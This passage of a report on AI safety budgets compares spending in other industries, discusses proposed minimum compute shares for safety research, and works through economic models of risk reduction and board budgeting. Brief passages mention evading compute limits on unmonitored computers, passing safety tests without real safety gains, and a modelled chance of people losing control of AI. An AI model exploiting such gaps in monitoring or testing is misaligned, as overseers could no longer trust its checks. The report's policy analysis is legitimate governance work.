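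*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, gives 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost as a lower bound for spending on safety. The range is only a rough guide, because the post relies on two technical documents, one of them a summary of answers from reactor vendors. Drug companies can't easily separate out a comparable figure, because a clinical trial tests on the same patients whether a drug works and whether it harms them.

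An AI developer can't simply adopt one of these percentages, because each covers different work. A developer that counted safety spending as broadly as JPMorgan counts controls might include lawyers and internal auditors, whereas Anthropic's figure of about 6% covers only computing for research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that choosing which activities to include is a key challenge even in measuring the total cost of developing AI. Safety spending is even harder to measure, because someone also has to judge what each activity is for.

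Governments also do part of the work in these industries. Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and drug regulators employ specialists to examine companies' evidence, and taxes or industry fees pay for them. AI developers have far fewer such examiners. A developer that spent the same share of revenue as a bank would therefore get less scrutiny overall, unless it also paid for the checks that regulators carry out in those industries. However, some of a bank's compliance spending goes on paperwork that protects nobody.

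Some safety costs are not recorded as safety spending because they are part of the product. The price of an airliner, for example, includes its spare hydraulic system. A developer that trained a model to be cautious from the start might record the cost as ordinary training and then need less monitoring. Its safety budget would look smaller than that of a competitor that built a reckless model and paid hundreds of people to watch it.

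Even a perfectly comparable percentage would show only what another industry spends, which may be too little. Meta's spending of billions of dollars did not prevent the dispute over children's safety that it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve.

### Proposals for a minimum share

The best-known proposal for AI comes from Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024). They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that training bigger models is enough to solve many capability problems but not the main safety problems, which therefore need dedicated work.

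The article contains no calculation showing why the share should be a third rather than a quarter. It also counts a wide range of work toward that share, from making models honest and understanding their inner workings to reducing bias and defending society against other people's misuse of AI. A company could therefore meet the target while spending little on the catastrophic risks that worry Bengio and colleagues most.

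More recent proposals set a share of computing power instead of money. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for American regulation, suggests that developers use at least 25% of all their computing for safety research and 70% for serving outside customers. This would leave only 5% for making models more capable.

Requiring a company to spend a third of its R&D budget on safety is weaker than requiring it to spend a quarter of all its computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) assumes that a company uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A third of that company's research computing would be about 18% of the total. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, safety would get 25% of all computing, which would be five-sixths of research computing because capability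 research would shrink so much.

ptd also proposes 25% of computing, but only once models reach a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The share is the midpoint of the 20–30% for nuclear plants. To choose the score, ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, which cost about $700 billion, with what is arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, which cost $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of that attack scored 169. If the danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes, AI attacks would match the nuclear disaster after another 34 to 39 points, or at a score of about 205.

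ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. It also delays the requirement until a single AI attack might do $700 billion of damage, when the point of the spending is to prevent such an attack. ptd calls the 25% "obviously, not enough" but thinks that companies might accept it, and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

Dean and Larsen would limit capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. They estimate that capping it at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving their own successors) by a year. In their example of a capped company, safeguard classifiers and research that doesn't improve capabilities each rise from 4% of computing to 11%. A capped company has no reason to invent wasteful safety projects, because it can sell its spare computing.

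### A fixed share and the problem of labels

A board can easily adopt a fixed share in advance, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Managers can't argue the budget down by producing a more optimistic estimate shortly before a launch. If the law applied the same share to every developer, none would fall behind its rivals by complying. A steady budget also puts researchers and testing systems in place before an emergency.

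Theoretical work gives some support for fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan compared constant shares chosen in advance with shares chosen once the research's effectiveness was known, and found that choosing early did only slightly worse under the conditions tested. The exception was safety work that also makes models more capable, as much real safety work does.

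That overlap also makes a fixed share easy to evade. Consider a hypothetical company that uses 6 of its 100 units of research computing for work that only improves safety, 64 for work that only improves capability, and 30 for work that does both. If it counts the mixed work as capability research, its safety share is 6%. If it counts the mixed work as safety research, the share is 36%, which exceeds the third that Bengio and colleagues want, even though the company uses its computing in exactly the same way. A minimum share therefore gives the company a strong incentive to count mixed work as safety research.

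Because regulators would struggle to classify such projects, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count towards the minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. This is a clever way to avoid having regulators classify each project, but companies might keep their most advanced models and methods out of the published experiments, making the research less relevant to the systems that matter most.

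To limit the damage from mistakes, the AI Futures Project would start the share at about 5% of all computing, low enough that it wouldn't matter if companies used all of it for capability research. Auditors would improve the rules before the share rose to 25%. The starting level would require little change from a company like Anthropic, which already uses about 4% of its total computing for safety research, according to the rough estimate from its accounts.

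Any minimum also needs someone to check the total. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could get round almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Like Dean and Larsen, he wants outside auditors to verify how companies use their computing. But even an honest, fully audited 25% measures only effort, because a company could comply by spending it on experiments that teach nobody anything.

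### How much society should pay

Economists ask how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a comparison to the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think that advanced AI poses at least as great a danger over the next decade. Jones admits that the analogy is limited and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount for Covid.

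His model has one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. This person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. At the best level of spending, the following holds:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a cautious first estimate, Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules, which is around 180 times the average American's annual consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so it would be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP.

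In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The main version assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,400 per American, every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the answer.

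| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years, not ten | 10.2% |
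| The person also values one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the main version of the model, because society gets most of the benefit sooner and can then stop spending.

If spending works badly enough, the best amount is zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar in the main version of the model brings about $3 of benefit. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the first dollar would bring 60 cents, so a selfish person would not spend it. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33%.

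That 33% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that safety spending is useless. He let the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP fall anywhere between 0% and 99% with equal likelihood, since there is no good evidence to narrow it down. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praises the simplicity of the analysis and accepts the "huge uncertainty" in its inputs, arguing that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. This seems right, but with such uncertain inputs the model is better for identifying which facts matter than for setting a budget. The most useful fact to know would be how much risk the next billion dollars removes.

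Jones makes a stronger case that present spending is too low than for any particular share of GDP. Even 1% of American GDP would be close to $300 billion a year, about 400 times the rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing for safety research. Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis, without relying on the interests of people in the distant future, and also conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

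These arguments are about what a whole society should pay, so they don't show what share of its revenue a company should spend. Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens. The person in his model can pay to make AI safer but can't delay its development, even though a delay might be the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

### Where the computing would come from

Gan's model of a developer allows for delay. It covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. The developer can take extra computing for safety from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer. Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the danger at each level and postpones the benefits of better models.

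Gan assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI during the period if the developer keeps the starting split of 50% capability research, 5% safety and 45% customers. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is not an estimate from data. If customers gave up 11.5% of the value of the service they would otherwise receive in those 18 months, safety's share could rise from 5% to nearly 15% throughout. If the developer did more of the extra safety work early on, with the same loss to customers, the chance of losing control would fall to 51%. If the assumed chance were 25% instead of 75%, it would fall to 14%.

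Early work is worth more because the knowledge it produces reduces all later risks. This is an argument against proposals that start with a small share and increase it as models become more dangerous, although the AI Futures Project has a practical reason for starting low.

Gan also assumes that computing brings strongly diminishing returns in safety research. Under this assumption, half of what safety researchers learn would come without any dedicated computing, for example from studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing they get. Raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% would therefore speed up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it to 25% would speed it up by 62%. If the real returns are smaller, a large minimum share will cost customers a lot and achieve little.

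Whether it is better to take computing for safety from customers or from capability research depends on what happens when the research period ends. If customers could immediately use all the computing that capability research no longer needed, they would lose a lot from delaying that moment, and it would be better to take the computing from them now. If they couldn't, it would be better to slow the research. A developer that already uses most of its computing for research also loses less time when it gives some up. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its computing spending goes on something other than paying customers, and on those figures Gan finds that it is better to take the computing from capability research.

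### Why a company would spend less than society

Both models calculate the best outcome for society, while a company considers its own gain. In an invented example, a developer's AI models create a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If the developer spent $1 billion a year on safeguards that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9%, the expected loss would fall by $1 billion a year, so society would break even.

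If the company would bear a fifth of the damage, the safeguards would reduce its own expected loss by $200 million but cost $1 billion. A company that cared only about its profits would not buy them unless they cut the chance of an accident by half instead of a tenth.

The gap affects some safeguards more than others, as the next table shows for four further invented measures. Each can be bought separately.

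| Measure | Yearly cost | Cut in society's expected loss | Cut in the company's expected loss | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | $100 million | $2 billion | $400 million | Both |
| Stronger protection against theft | $300 million | $1 billion | $200 million | Society only |
| Outside testing of every model | $500 million | $800 million | $160 million | Society only |
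| A second monitoring system | $600 million | $400 million | $80 million | Neither |

The company would spend $100 million, while society would want it to spend $900 million. An outsider who saw only that the company had paid for a good monitoring system might conclude that it took safety seriously, even though the company would be leaving out two measures that are well worth their cost.

If the company's revenue is $20 billion, the best amount for society is 4.5% of revenue. A legal minimum of 2% would still leave out worthwhile measures, and a minimum of 10% would pay for the second monitoring system and a good deal of waste. The right percentage depends on the products and safeguards, so a regulator would need to know roughly what is in the table to set it well.

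Making the company liable for more of the damage would narrow the gap, but not for losses larger than the company can pay. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that insurance and compensation funds assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the article calls for licences and independent tests before deployment. Jones raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax could fund work that benefits every developer but that no single company has enough reason to pay for, though each company would still have to pay for its own monitoring and security.

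### Budgeting by result

A board can also set a safety requirement instead of a spending percentage. It then asks what meeting the requirement would cost, and either provides the money or gives up the release.

The invented cyber model from the start of the report makes a profit of $300 million a year. Its safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attacks, but the board's risk limit requires them to stop 99, which would cost $40 million. Suppose the board sets aside 5% of the profit, or $15 million, for enforcement. It would then spend its whole budget and still have five times the risk it allows. A board that budgets by result would spend the $40 million and keep the other $260 million. If the safeguards cost $400 million, it would not release the model. If they cost $5 million, it would spend only that rather than the full $15 million.

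Under the AI Futures Project's preferred regulation, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could stay below the limit by improving its monitoring, adopting a safer design or slowing down. A limit on risk would slow progress when the danger is greatest, whereas a fixed cap on research computing tends to slow it most at relatively low levels of capability.

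The limit in the example also matters, because three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The AI Futures Project calls its own figure "enormously high" by aviation standards, but thinks even this might be very hard to achieve if AI systems improve rapidly.

Under other proposals, too, spending alone would not count as compliance. The Washington think tank IFP would have companies move computing and staff from automated AI research to safety work or new applications only if the research crosses a set risk threshold. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that developers would not exceed before reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A developer that had spent billions without reaching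 the milestone would still have to wait.

Budgeting by result works only if the requirement is measurable and those who profit cannot waive it. Otherwise management can declare that whatever it can afford is adequate, or directors can relax the requirement when meeting it becomes expensive. Even if the required test score is fixed, engineers may learn to pass the test without making the model safer. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press the assessors to find their models safe.

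It also does little for long-term research. A method for understanding models may take three years to develop, and no release next month depends on it, so a board that paid only for what it needed to meet current requirements might never fund it. The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in its limit on risk, which would reward companies for keeping the danger low now but perhaps not for solving harder problems later.

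A board could therefore use both methods, with a fixed minimum for research and a budget by result for enforcement. It would set the minimum largely by judgement, since neither the comparisons nor the models can supply a reliable figure. An outsider would check what counts towards it. For enforcement, the board would need to keep some testers and computing in reserve. Without that reserve, if a model failed its safety test a week before launch, the board would have to delay the release while it found a trained team, even if it had the money to pay for one.
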